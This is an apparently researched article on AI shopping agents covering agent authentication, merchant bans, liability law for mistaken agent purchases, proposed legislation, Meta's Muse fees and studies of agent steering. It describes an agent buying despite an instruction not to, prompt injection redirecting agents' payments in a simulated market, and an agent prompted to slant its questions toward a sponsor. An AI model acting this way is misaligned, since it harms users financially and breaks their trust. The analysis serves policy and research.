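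There can be an innocent reason for Comet to send Chrome's header. Comet is built on the same open-source code as Chrome, and some other browsers built on that code also send Chrome's header, partly because websites sometimes malfunction when they don't recognize a browser. The header doesn't prove which program sent it, since any program can send any text, and malicious software can also claim to be Chrome.

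Web Bot Auth, which OpenAI wants shops to recognize, replaces the claim with a signature. The provider publishes a public key at a web address it controls and signs the agent's requests with the matching private key. A simplified request looks like this:

```
GET /printer-paper HTTP/1.1
Host: shop.example
User-Agent: ExampleAgent/1.0
Signature-Agent: "https://agents.provider.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@authority" "signature-agent");
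    created=1796126400; expires=1796126700;
    keyid="(identifies the key)"; tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:(the signature):
```

The shop fetches the public key from the address in `Signature-Agent` and uses it to check the signature. `@authority` is the shop's own web address, so nobody can reuse the signature at another shop. The signature here expires after five minutes. A valid signature shows that the request came from someone holding the provider's key.

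This method doesn't show that a user asked for anything, or even that there is a user. If the agent has also signed in to a customer's account, the shop knows which provider's agent is in whose account, but still has to trust the provider's claim that the customer sent the agent. The method also suits cloud agents better than Comet's design, because a provider can protect a private key more easily on its own servers than on millions of home computers.

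Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, adds shopping information to the same kind of signature. Visa approves the participating agents, and the shop checks their signatures against registered keys. The signed request indicates whether the agent is browsing or ready to pay. It can also carry payment information and details that help the shop match the customer to an existing account, so the shop can treat the agent as a returning customer's assistant rather than an anonymous bot.

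| Method | What it proves about the agent | What it proves about the user |
|---|---|---|
| User-agent header | Nothing | Nothing |
| Web Bot Auth | Which provider's key signed the request | Nothing |
| Trusted Agent Protocol | That Visa has approved the agent | Which customer the agent says it is acting for, but not what that customer asked for |

A hijacked agent would pass all of these checks, because it would still sign its requests with the same key. To learn what the user permitted, the shop needs something more, such as an AP2 mandate or a token that names both user and agent.

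### Refusals by Amazon and United

In November 2025, Amazon added two of OpenAI's bots to its robots.txt, a file in which a website lists the bots it doesn't want visiting. One of them, ChatGPT-User, fetches live pages when somebody asks ChatGPT a question. According to Modern Retail (2025), these bots help answer around 50 million shopping queries a day. But eMarketer's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* notes that the file isn't legally binding and that bots can ignore it. The block therefore works only on bots that identify themselves accurately and follow the file.

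Amazon extended its ban to Muse on 20 September 2026, twelve days after Meta released it. Shoppers who sent Muse to the store then saw a popup saying that an "unauthorized AI agent" violated conditions they had agreed to. Constantin reports that Meta had declined a request to remove Amazon from Muse. Amazon complained that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' credentials. Meta had said at launch that Muse can use passwords without seeing them.

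An Amazon spokesperson compared agents to food delivery apps, which deal openly with restaurants and accept that some don't want to take part. The comparison is fair up to a point, but a delivery app lists the restaurant's food under its own brand and takes a cut, whereas a shopper who sends an agent to Amazon already has an account there and pays Amazon directly. Under Amazon's position, an agent would also have to do more than identify itself. It would have to leave if Amazon said no.

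United Airlines announced a similar ban on 11 November. It covers booking flights, checking in passengers and changing accounts, according to Slashdot's *United Airlines Bans AI Agents From Booking Flights On Behalf of Travelers* (2026). Campbell (2026) reports in *United is restricting AI agents from booking flights* that the airline believes agents create security risks and may violate federal transportation and aviation rules. Check-in illustrates the second concern, because airlines ask about dangerous goods and an agent can answer without knowing what is in the suitcase.

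That would justify making the passenger answer in person, but not refusing to let an agent choose a seat or pay a fare. Schlappig (2026), in *United Airlines Bans "AI Agents," Claims It's To "Protect Customers"*, warns that the broad wording could also affect tools for finding flights bookable with miles, which travelers used long before AI agents.

United bans only "unauthorized" agents, and Amazon's chief executive has told investors that the company is talking to builders of shopping agents, so both may eventually admit some. Other companies already admit agents on their own terms. Schwab offers a connection that can't move money, and Walmart has said it will let customers set spending limits for agents. But users can't insist on an agent of their choice, because the service decides which agents to admit and what they may do.

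### What a user can pass on

A user can share a password with an agent without having the right to share all the access it gives. If a gym member lends a friend a key card, the gym can still turn the friend away even though the card works, because the membership covers only one person. Similarly, an Amazon customer has the right to delegate only the access that Amazon allows customers to pass on.

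This limit is hard to enforce as long as agents can pass as their users, and the August ruling gives providers more reason to conceal their agents. A provider that runs its agent on the user's computer now has some protection from the CFAA whether or not the agent identifies itself, and signing every request makes the agent easy to block.

The law could change those incentives by limiting a service's grounds for refusing an agent that identifies itself. Powers of attorney are a precedent. In many US states, a court can order a bank to accept a valid power of attorney that it refused without good reason, because the document would be of little use if banks could ignore it. A similar rule for AI agents might require a shop to admit any agent that names its provider and proves its user's permission, unless the shop has a specific security or legal reason to refuse.

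Shops would have a reasonable objection to being forced to admit AI agents. A person who abuses a power of attorney can be sued or prosecuted, but an AI agent can't, so a shop would want to know who will pay if the agent orders the wrong thing.

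## Who pays when an agent exceeds its instructions

*Can You Get Your Money Back* (Bramwell, 2026) calls the legal protections for people whose agents make financial mistakes "murky". US law has detailed rules for payments made by thieves and by relatives who borrow a card, but how those rules apply to AI agents is largely untested.

Stuff's *An AI agent spent your money* (2026), by Aashis Luitel, who teaches AI at the University of the Cumberlands, gives the example of a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent orders one anyway. The retailer's records show an order from the user's account, the agent provider's show the instruction not to buy, and the payment service's show the charge. All these records may be accurate, but none links the charge to the task.

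*Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (Wagman, 2026) gives the other example. A user asks an agent to book a family holiday within a $5,000 budget. The agent books nonrefundable flights on the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. It also accepts a counteroffer from the airline's agent that quietly removes the checked bags. Every payment is within the agent's authority, and every merchant delivers what the agent ordered.

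Payment law deals mostly with missing permission. It therefore gives the shirt buyer some arguments and the holidaymaker very few.

### Agency law and software that is not a legal agent

In law, an agent is someone who acts for another person, called the principal. An agent has actual authority to do what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants, based on the principal's words and conduct. An agent has apparent authority when something the principal said or did leads an outsider reasonably to believe that the agent has permission. Either kind of authority is enough to hold the principal to a deal.

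Suppose the user had sent her nephew to look for the shirt. Since she told him not to buy it, he had no actual authority to buy it. But if she had given him the login to her shop account, with her card stored in it, the shop could argue that he had apparent authority, because it didn't know about her private instruction. She might have to pay the shop, but she could recover the money from her nephew. If he had booked the holiday, she would probably owe the airline and the hotel, and could claim against him for carelessness.

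If she uses software instead of the nephew, she has no agent to claim against. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of US law published in 2006, treats a computer program as a tool of the person using it, not as a legal agent. A program can't consent to act for someone or pay damages. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) makes the same point about agents with wallets. She would have to claim against the software's provider instead, whose terms may limit its liability. Many states also restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses.

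Treating an AI agent as a tool tends to favor the shop, because an order placed with a person's tool is generally that person's own order. A court might instead apply the rules for human agents by analogy, but the doctrine of apparent authority would often still favor the shop.

### Contracts made by electronic agents

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law from 1999 that every state except New York has adopted, defines an electronic agent as, roughly, a program that acts without a person reviewing each step. Under the act, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no human knew what the agents were agreeing to. The airline's counteroffer fits this description closely, so the holidaymaker can't get out of the contract merely because nobody read the counteroffer.

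The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 has a similar rule. A court cannot reject a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to make it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". That condition does not settle the shirt dispute, because the user and the shop disagree about whether the order was hers.

UETA also lets people undo some errors. If someone orders ten shirts instead of one from an automated shop that gave them no chance to correct the mistake, they can cancel by reporting it promptly and returning the goods unused. The rule fits poorly when the user's own agent orders the extra shirts, because the user didn't make the error and most checkouts have a confirmation page, which the agent presumably clicked through. Whether the rule could still cover the user is untested.

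Otherwise, the ordinary law of mistake applies, which generally helps a buyer only if the seller knew or should have known about the mistake, or caused it, or if enforcing the deal would be grossly unfair. The holidaymaker might have a case over the bags if the airline's agent concealed the change. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed, and rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The holidaymaker's airline did not mislead anyone about the weekend, since it sold the flights that the holidaymaker's agent requested.

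The easiest remedies are often ordinary returns and cancellations. Many shops would take back an unwanted purchase. US rules have long let passengers who book directly with an airline at least a week before departure cancel within 24 hours without a penalty. A user who catches an agent's mistaken booking the same evening may therefore get the whole fare back, but may get nothing after a week.

### Debit cards and bank transfers

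In the US, Regulation E covers debit cards and most electronic transfers from consumers' accounts. The eCFR text defines a transfer as unauthorized if someone other than the consumer initiates it without actual authority and the consumer receives no benefit from it. A user who wears a shirt that her agent bought against her instructions would therefore weaken her claim that the transfer was unauthorized.

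Consumers have strong protection against unauthorized transfers. *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* (Benton, 2025) explains that a customer who reports a lost or stolen card within two business days of learning about it owes at most $50. A slower report can raise that to $500. If the customer waits more than 60 days after the bank sends a statement showing the first unauthorized transfer, liability for later transfers is unlimited. The bank can't raise these limits by contract or because the customer was careless.

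But the definition excludes transfers by anyone the consumer gave an "access device", meaning a card, code or other means of accessing the account. If a father gives his son a debit card to buy milk and the son buys a games console, the father pays for the console. He is protected only from transfers made after he tells the bank that his son may no longer use the card.

An agent holding its user's card number or bank password looks a lot like the son. However, the regulation defines a person as a human being or an organization, according to the copy of the text on Lexaris. Software is neither. This might seem to free the user from the exception, but the definition of an unauthorized transfer also requires "a person other than the consumer". If the agent isn't a person, its purchase may not count as unauthorized in the first place. The outcome depends on who, in law, initiated the payment:

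| Who initiated the payment for the shirt? | Likely result under Regulation E |
|---|---|
| The user, with the agent as a tool | Not unauthorized, so the user pays |
| The provider, an organization to which the user gave access | The exception applies, so the user pays |
| The agent itself | The definition doesn't clearly cover it, so the user probably pays |
| An attacker, through text planted on a web page | Probably unauthorized, so the bank bears most of the loss |

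The user loses under the first three readings. A court might resist that result because Congress passed the underlying law to protect consumers, but the user would be asking it to read the text beyond its ordinary meaning. The last row is uncertain too. The attacker never received the card from the user, but the bank could reply that the payment came from an agent that had.

The holiday payments are easier to classify. The agent had authority to spend up to $5,000, so they were probably authorized, even if it chose poorly.

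PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (24 November 2026) reported that the bank was telling customers they are responsible for what their agents do with their money. Under the rules Benton describes, a bank cannot use such a notice to make customers pay more for an unauthorized transfer. The notice is accurate for purchases that fall under the exception, but it does not necessarily determine who is liable when an agent is hijacked.

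Users should also tell the bank when they stop trusting an agent. Disconnecting the agent in the provider's app may leave a copied card number usable, and under Regulation E customers remain responsible for transfers made by someone they gave access to until they notify the bank.

Some assistant providers might owe customers the same duties as a bank. According to the CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs*, a company counts as a financial institution if it issues an access device and agrees to provide electronic transfers. A provider that gave its agents their own means of paying from users' bank accounts might meet that test. If it did, it would have to investigate errors. No court appears to have decided whether the provider of a personal assistant qualifies.

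### Credit cards

For credit cards, CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions* caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorized use at $50. Its definition of unauthorized use also requires that the cardholder receive no benefit, but is narrower in one respect, excluding use by anyone with actual, implied or apparent authority. State law determines who has that authority.

The official commentary treats relatives the same way the debit rule does. A cardholder who lets a family member or coworker use the card is liable when that person exceeds the permission, until the cardholder notifies the card company. If a court treated the agent as a family member, the shirt buyer would owe the full price.

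Her conduct after the purchase could also matter. In a D.C. Circuit decision published by FindLaw, an employee had neither actual nor implied authority to use a company's American Express card, so the case depended on apparent authority. Courts in such disputes have considered whether the cardholder kept paying the bills without objecting. A user who pays for months without objecting may find it hard to argue later that the card company should have known the agent lacked permission.

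The rule protects victims of theft much better. If someone without authority orders goods online using only the card number and the other details printed on the card, the cardholder owes nothing, not even the $50. So if planted text makes an agent paste the number into a criminal's form, and the criminal then uses it to shop online, the user should be well protected. But if the same text makes the agent place the order itself, the card company can argue that the user gave the agent permission to use the card.

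Credit card customers, unlike ordinary debit card customers, also have the right to take a complaint about a purchase to the card company if the merchant won't resolve it. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) notes that the two kinds of card give shoppers different grounds for a dispute.

The complaint right is of little help in either example. It generally covers only purchases of more than $50 made in the customer's home state or within 100 miles of their address. The shirt costs too little to qualify. The holiday costs enough, but state law would have to determine where an online booking took place. The customer can also raise only claims that would succeed against the merchant, and the airline and hotel supplied what the agent ordered. The customer might have a claim over the removed bags if the airline's agent misled the customer's agent.

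### The European requirement to approve an amount and a payee

The European Union controls the moment of payment more tightly. Under its second Payment Services Directive, which the EU is replacing, banks must generally use strong customer authentication for online payments. This means checking at least two of three things: something the customer knows (such as a PIN), has (such as a phone) or is (such as a fingerprint). The approval must also be tied to "a specific amount and a specific payee", and it becomes invalid if either changes.

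A $5,000 holiday budget can't meet this requirement by itself because it specifies no payee and only a maximum amount. An AP2 mandate that allows either of two shops up to a price limit has the same problem. A European user would normally have to approve the airline and hotel charges separately, much as in ChatGPT Wallet.

The user might still approve a flight for the wrong weekend. The rule requires the approval screen to show the amount and the payee but not the travel dates, so the user might see only the airline's name and a reasonable fare. The screen would also have to show the dates for the user to catch the mistake.

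The agent could buy the shirt without authentication, because banks may skip it for online payments of up to €30, within limits on the number of consecutive payments. Banks may also skip it for payees the customer has listed as trusted and for repeated payments of the same amount to the same payee. Providers that want agents to buy without supervision in Europe will probably try to use these exemptions.

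European customers start a dispute in a better position. A payment is authorized only if the payer consented to it, and a record that someone used the card does not necessarily prove consent. If the bank did not require strong authentication, the customer generally bears none of the loss from an unauthorized payment unless they acted fraudulently. The shirt buyer could point to her instruction not to buy. The bank could answer that she consented when she connected the agent to her card, and which argument would win is untested.

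### Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced S. 5051 on 21 July 2026. The U.S. Senate's official record, *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), lists him as the only sponsor and shows that the bill went to the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. It still appeared to be there in early December 2026. If the bill hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse, and a senator would have to introduce it again.

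The *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, a June 2026 discussion draft from Sen. Mark Warner's office, would create a legal category called the "custodial user agent". This is software that a user has expressly authorized to deal with a large online platform in a transparent, documented, limited and revocable way. A platform is large if it has more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in a month. Users would have a right to send such an agent, and the platform would have to admit it on fair terms. The platform could turn away agents that failed reasonable security standards, but it would have to report each refusal to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and the agent's provider could appeal.

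Providers would have to register with the FTC and accept duties that no contract could waive. An agent could not act in a way "inconsistent with the directions or reasonable expectations of the user". It would have to use the care of an ordinarily prudent person and keep real-time records that the user could request. The shirt order clearly breaches the first duty. The holiday booking may breach the duty of care, because a prudent person would check the weekend before buying nonrefundable flights.

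The draft gives NIST, the US standards agency, 180 days after enactment to identify open protocols, or develop standards if none exist. These would cover limited, revocable credentials for agents, checks on an agent's identity and registration, immediate revocation, and auditable records. The deadline looks ambitious because, according to Stuff, NIST has postponed work on consumer agents in its own agent identity project. The bill's technical prerequisites were also not yet in place, according to Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation*.

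For the two users, the main objection is that establishing a breach of duty does not determine who bears the loss. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, points out that the bill does not allocate losses among consumers, sellers, platforms and providers, or settle when an agent can legally bind its user. The FTC could seek penalties for the shirt order, counting each affected user as a separate violation, and the user could still owe $30. The hotel's own website might have too few customers to count as a large platform. The firm also warns that forcing platforms to admit agents could give attackers more ways in.

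### Luitel's chain of evidence

Luitel wants to make it possible to prove what happened. He argues that five things must be in place:

1. A verifiable record ties together the user's account, the particular agent at a particular time, and the task.
2. The limits apply to that task, and not just to the account.
3. Every company's records of the transaction can be linked.
4. Somebody checks the limits before each action.
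5. Any later change to the records can be detected.

In the shirt example, the provider would turn the request into limits such as "search for 15 minutes, no purchase". The user would approve the limits, and the provider would sign them. Each request would then carry a random task reference, which the provider, the retailer and the payment service would record. At checkout, the retailer would read the signed limits and refuse the order because they forbid buying, even though the agent's token otherwise permitted checkout. The user would get a plain receipt showing that her agent had tried to buy the shirt and failed.

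This would solve the shirt problem. Luitel notes that the same gap in the evidence could also affect a $40,000 transfer or a prescription refill. AP2's signed records already supply part of the chain, but he notes that they don't settle who bears the loss or how long companies must keep the evidence.

But the design depends on broad cooperation. Retailers would have to build new checks that mainly block sales, and one retailer that skipped them could break the chain. Shared references also make it easier to track a user across companies, so Luitel wants them to be short-lived and visible only to the participants.

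Better evidence would help the holidaymaker less. If the limits were "$5,000, flights and a hotel", the bookings could satisfy all five conditions and still be wrong. The records would help only if the user had given the dates and the provider had kept them. They could then prove that the agent misread the request, but deciding who pays for the mistake would still require a rule.

### Placing the loss on whoever can prevent it most cheaply

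Wagman proposes deciding who bears the loss before disputes arise. One way would be to assign it to whoever could have avoided the harm at the lowest cost, which would give that party a reason to prevent such harm. That party could be a user who gave an ambiguous instruction, a provider whose model misread it, a merchant whose agent extracted worse terms, a platform that ranked the options or the company that made the payment. A predictable allocation also lets insurers price the risk.

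Her precedent is the introduction of chip cards. Card networks made whichever party had not adopted chip technology bear certain losses from counterfeit cards, which gave shops and banks a strong reason to upgrade. Applied to the two examples, her test might work like this:

| Failure | Who could prevent it most cheaply | How |
|---|---|---|
| The agent buys the shirt despite the instruction | Provider | Give the agent no means of payment during a search |
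| Wrong weekend, though the user gave the dates | Provider | Compare the dates in ordinary software before paying |
| Wrong weekend, and the user gave no dates | User or provider | State the dates, or ask for them |
| The counteroffer removes the bags | Airline | Disclose the change clearly |
| The hotel is 40 minutes from the beach | Unclear | Depends on what the user asked for and what the hotel advertised |

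The last row shows the weakness of the test, which is that people can argue at length about whether an instruction was clear. It was much easier to establish whether a shop had a chip terminal. Nobody will pay to settle that dispute over a $30 shirt. Providers that had to cover such losses would also charge more or ask for approval more often, and some users would blame the agent for purchases they merely regretted. Wagman doubts that the companies now writing payment standards will agree on a rule, since each would prefer the loss to fall on someone else. She also wants agents to owe their users a duty of loyalty, because a provider that earns money from merchants has a conflict of interest.

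A regulator could start with a narrower rule that makes the provider pay when its agent breaks an explicit instruction. A New York enforcement attorney took much the same position at the November panel that PYMNTS covered. In June 2026, New York's financial regulator was already working out how its consumer protections apply to agents, according to Ashurst Perkins Coie's *New York’s Financial Regulator Turns its Attention to Agentic Commerce*. The provider would need to keep the original instruction in a form it could not quietly alter, as Luitel proposes. The rule would cover the whole cost of the shirt, but would cover the flights only if the user had told the agent which weekend to book.

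## Meta's Muse and experiments on who steers an agent's purchases

A rule that makes the provider pay when its agent breaks an explicit instruction doesn't compensate a user whose agent follows every instruction but picks the shop that benefits the provider most. This is a practical concern with Meta's assistant, Muse, because Meta plans to charge merchants a fee when Muse helps them make a sale.

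### What Muse can do and how Meta plans to pay for it

Muse is open to adults, who can message it in its own app or in WhatsApp, Ortutay (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*. Muse can handle mail and payments, fill in forms and negotiate for its user. It also acts on what it remembers. In Meta's example, it turns a recipe the user saved on Instagram into a grocery list. A separate agent, the Sentinel, runs on the same cloud computer as Muse and has to approve everything Muse sends to the internet.

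More than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up Muse by 21 October, six weeks after its release, and a quarter of them used it daily, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*. Shopping was the most common use, and the average purchase was more than $200. In the first week, Meta had to ask Stripe, which handles the payments, to raise credit limits.

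Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said at the company's Connect conference in September that Meta would eventually profit from Muse by "taking a small fee from transactions" (Reece, 2026, *Muse’s mission*). On the October earnings call, he said he expected businesses to pay this fee, while users who want more advanced models or heavier use could subscribe. He also said Meta would try to make money from Muse "somewhat sooner" than it usually does with a new product, partly because Muse costs so much to run (Sunny, *Meta's Muse AI*).

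Meta earns several hundred dollars a year from each American user of its existing apps, and Zuckerberg expects Muse to bring in even more. With an illustrative 5% fee on purchases, a user would have to spend $6,000 a year through Muse, equivalent to 30 purchases of $200, for Meta to earn $300 from fees.

Constantin reported in November that OpenAI was not taking a cut of ChatGPT Wallet purchases "for now". The user approves each purchase. If OpenAI let agents buy without approval and then introduced a fee, users would have less chance to notice the fee's effect.

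### A purchase within every limit

Suppose a user asks an agent for a particular suitcase and sets a limit of $200. One shop sells it for $140 and another for $190, with the same delivery and returns. The user could also repair the old suitcase at home. The provider's income from each choice depends on the fee:

| Fee | Buy for $140 | Buy for $190 | Repair the old suitcase |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $0 | $0 |
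| 5%, paid only by the dearer shop | $0 | $9.50 | $0 |
| 5%, paid by both shops | $7 | $9.50 | $0 |
| $5 per sale, paid by both shops | $5 | $5 | $0 |

In the second row, the provider earns $9.50 if the user overpays by $50. Charging both shops the same percentage removes most of the reason to favor one of them, but the provider still earns more from higher prices. *Querying with Conflicts of Interest* (2026) describes the same conflict at shopping websites that charge sellers a percentage. A flat fee also removes the incentive to favor higher prices, but the provider still earns nothing by advising the user to keep the old suitcase.

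None of the usual controls would stop the $190 purchase. It is under the spending limit, and a signed mandate that allows both shops would permit it. The user might approve it on a payment screen that doesn't show the cheaper offer. The Sentinel can stop Muse from sending data or money without permission, but Muse has permission to make this purchase.

Meta says it doesn't share Muse conversations with its advertising systems. That protects privacy, but a merchant's fee could still influence what Muse recommends. The fee was still only planned in October, and there is no public evidence that Muse favors merchants who pay. Reece, a software developer, thinks transaction fees may avoid some of advertising's harm, because advertising rewards a company for holding people's attention. That is plausible, since an agent doesn't earn a fee by wasting its user's time.

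The stores an agent can access also affect what its user buys. Amazon blocks Muse, so a user who relies on Muse may miss a lower price there even if Meta isn't trying to hide it. Meta is working with Shopify, Walmart and others on a Personal Agent Protocol, under which a user's agent would deal with a business's agent instead of its website. Osmonbekov notes that such a system would give Meta more influence over which sellers people find.

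### What makes an agent choose a product

Shops can steer agents without paying the provider. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock online shop to measure how (*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, 2025). Each page showed eight products of one kind, such as toothpaste or fitness watches, in two rows of four. The agent had to choose one that would suit a typical person.

For each of eight product types, the researchers generated 500 versions of the page. They randomized the order of the products, their prices, ratings and review counts, and which products carried labels, so that they could separate the effect of a label from the quality of the product carrying it.

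They then estimated a coefficient, *β*, for each feature. If an agent would otherwise choose a product with probability *p*, adding the feature changes that probability to

*p* × e^*β* / (1 − *p* + *p* × e^*β*).

For Claude Sonnet 4, the coefficient for an "Overall Pick" label was 1.06, so a product with a 10% chance of selection would rise to 24.3%. Here are the effects of several features on a product that starts at 10%:

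| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 stars | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Move from bottom row to top row | 27.4% | 24.0% | 13.5% |

The shop's endorsement made agents more likely to choose a product, and this effect was far larger than the drop caused by marking a product as an advertisement. With Claude Sonnet 4, a seller whose product received the "Overall Pick" label could have raised the price by 92% without making the product less likely to be chosen. The shop decides which product gets that label and where each product appears, so it has a lot of influence over an agent that is supposed to work for the buyer.

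Telling the agents to ignore position did little to reduce its effect. Replacing the web page with a plain text list didn't remove the effect, which suggests that a protocol for agents won't solve the problem by itself.

Sellers could influence the agents too. Allouah and colleagues had a second AI model rewrite one product's description without inventing features. The new description made no statistically significant difference in three-quarters of the tests, but in the rest it often made a large one. For example, one mousepad's share of GPT-4.1's purchases rose by 21.8 percentage points.

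Buyers can lose out even if the shop and its sellers don't conspire. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) describes how the sellers who bid the most for advertising can end up in the positions that agents favor. The shop earns more from the bids and the sellers get more orders, even if neither knows that the agent has a bias.

### Manipulation and the first offer

In the market Meta envisions, a shop's agent could also answer questions and make offers. Microsoft researchers simulated such a market in *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025). Customers' agents searched for Mexican restaurants or building contractors, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents, and paid for an order. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, all fictional.

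The researchers let some businesses cheat in their descriptions with false awards, made-up reviews, warnings about food poisoning at competitors, and two kinds of prompt injection. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these tactics. GPT-4o and some smaller models were more vulnerable, and prompt injection often redirected all of their payments to the cheating business.

Even the models that resisted manipulation strongly preferred whichever offer arrived first. Agents accepted the first offer 60% to 100% of the time and almost never accepted the third, which Bansal and colleagues summarize as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for speed over quality. The gap was smaller in some cases, as when GPT-4.1 chose the first contractor's offer 60% of the time and the third's 13.3% of the time.

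A business could exploit this bias without lying to anyone, by answering faster than its competitors. Whoever runs the market could also decide whose message arrives first. A provider's software could probably fix the bias by holding the offers for a minute, then showing them to the model together in random order.

### A test on newer models

Developers have since replaced the models in both studies, and the newer ones are harder to steer. In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) tested agents in nine realistic mock marketplaces, including sites for groceries, lodging and secondhand goods. Each request had one best answer, such as the cheapest laptop that met certain requirements. They ran every task twice, once on a neutral site and once on a version that used eight common sales techniques, including sponsored placement, urgent messages and charges that appear late. The products,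 facts and prices were the same in both versions.

Across five model families, agents bought the best product 78.6% of the time on the neutral sites and 17.3% on the others. The strongest model in this comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol with little time to reason, fell from 91.0% to 53.8%.

On the general shopping site, sponsored placement alone cut that model's success from 100% to 63.3%. This is consistent with Allouah and colleagues' finding that a "Sponsored" label made agents less likely to choose a product, because that study held the product's position fixed. A real advertiser also gets a better position, which can easily outweigh the label's effect.

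More capable models did better. With little reasoning and all eight techniques in use, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 never found the best product on the shopping site, while GPT-5.5 found it 11.7% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 51.7%. Allowing GPT-5.6 Sol more reasoning raised its rate to 90%. But in a catalog of 2,112 products, the same model succeeded in 90% of runs on the neutral site and in none of 50 runs on the site using the techniques. In each of those 50 runs, it stopped on the first of 88 pages and bought a product that met the user's stated requirements but wasn't the best.

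As with the suitcase, a check on the stated requirements would have passed all 50 purchases. But the test was harsher than most real shopping because the sites never promoted the best product, which real shops sometimes do. A second-best laptop may also be only slightly worse.

Li and colleagues also reduced the problem by making the agent write down the user's goal before browsing and check its choice against that goal before paying. This raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate in the large catalog from zero to 80%, but helped a smaller open model, Qwen3.5-27B, much less.

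None of the three studies tested Muse Spark, the model behind Muse, so their results don't show how Muse behaves. The studies also predate or leave out OpenAI's GPT-6 models. The trend suggests that newer agents would do better, but shops will presumably adapt their sales techniques to them.

### Whether people notice a weaker agent

An agent can also cost its user money by bargaining badly. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which Claude agents bought and sold real belongings for 69 of the company's employees in December 2025. Claude interviewed each employee about what they wanted to trade and at what price. The agents then negotiated for a week without consulting anyone.

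Anthropic ran four copies of the market. In two, everyone was represented by Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Employees didn't know which model represented them. Only one of the all-Opus markets led to real exchanges, and the agents in it made 186 deals worth a little over $4,000.

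For the same item, a seller with Opus got $2.68 more on average than a seller with Haiku, and a buyer with Opus paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12, so these differences were considerable. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

People barely noticed the difference between the agents. On a scale where 4 meant that a deal was fair to both sides, Opus's deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku. The group is too small to rule out a modest preference for Opus, but the survey gives little reason to think that people could reliably tell which agent had served them better, even though they saw the results of all four markets side by side, which an ordinary user would not.

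Telling an agent to bargain hard didn't produce significantly better prices, so users with the weaker model couldn't close the price gap by changing their instructions. This matters for Muse because Meta plans to charge for its more advanced models. A free user might pay a few dollars more on many purchases and never learn that a subscription would have been cheaper.

### Steering through the questions an agent asks

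Jiapeng Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, tested whether a provider could favor a merchant by choosing what to ask the user, without directly altering the final recommendation. One model asked a simulated shopper a question about two products, and a second model recommended one of them based on the answer. The second model wasn't told which product had a sponsor.

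In 40 test cases, the second model recommended the sponsored product 40% of the time after a neutral question. Telling the first model that the platform would benefit from a particular sale, while also telling it to stay helpful, did not change that rate. But when it was told to ask about the sponsored product's strength and leave out the rival product's, the rate rose to 70%.

The products and shoppers were artificial, and the harmful version needed an explicit instruction, so this is evidence that the method works, but not that any provider uses it. Li also cites experiments by Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro with 2,012 human participants, in which a persuasive AI conversation led many more people to choose sponsored e-books than ordinary search placement did. Those people were not significantly less likely to keep their book when offered a dollar instead, so it isn't clear that they were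 worse off.

### A duty of loyalty

Wagman models her proposed duty of loyalty on financial regulation, which dealt with a similar conflict of interest among brokers and investment advisers. A broker who earns a larger commission on one fund has a reason to recommend it even if another would suit the client better.

US advisers have a fiduciary duty to serve the client's interest, and must either remove conflicts or disclose them fully enough for the client to give informed consent. Brokers have been subject to Regulation Best Interest since 2020. They can still earn commissions, but they can't put their own interest ahead of a retail customer's when they recommend an investment. They must also disclose important conflicts, and their firms can't run sales contests that reward staff for selling particular securities within a limited period.

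In the suitcase example, this kind of rule would let Meta collect a fee but forbid Muse from choosing the $190 offer because of it. Meta would have to tell the user about the fee, ideally on the screen where the user approves the purchase. Meta couldn't accept a bonus from a luggage company for selling a certain number of suitcases in December. Muse would also have to mention the repair if it had good reason to think the user would prefer that. This last requirement is the hardest to define, because people often want a new suitcase for reasons they don't explain.

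Wagman wants an independent party to be able to verify compliance. The paired design in CAVEAT suggests a test in which an auditor gives the agent the same requests and offers, with merchant fees in only half of the runs. If the agent chooses the best offer in a share *R*₀ of the runs without fees and a share *R*₁ of the runs with them, then *R*₀ − *R*₁ measures how much the fees distort its choices.

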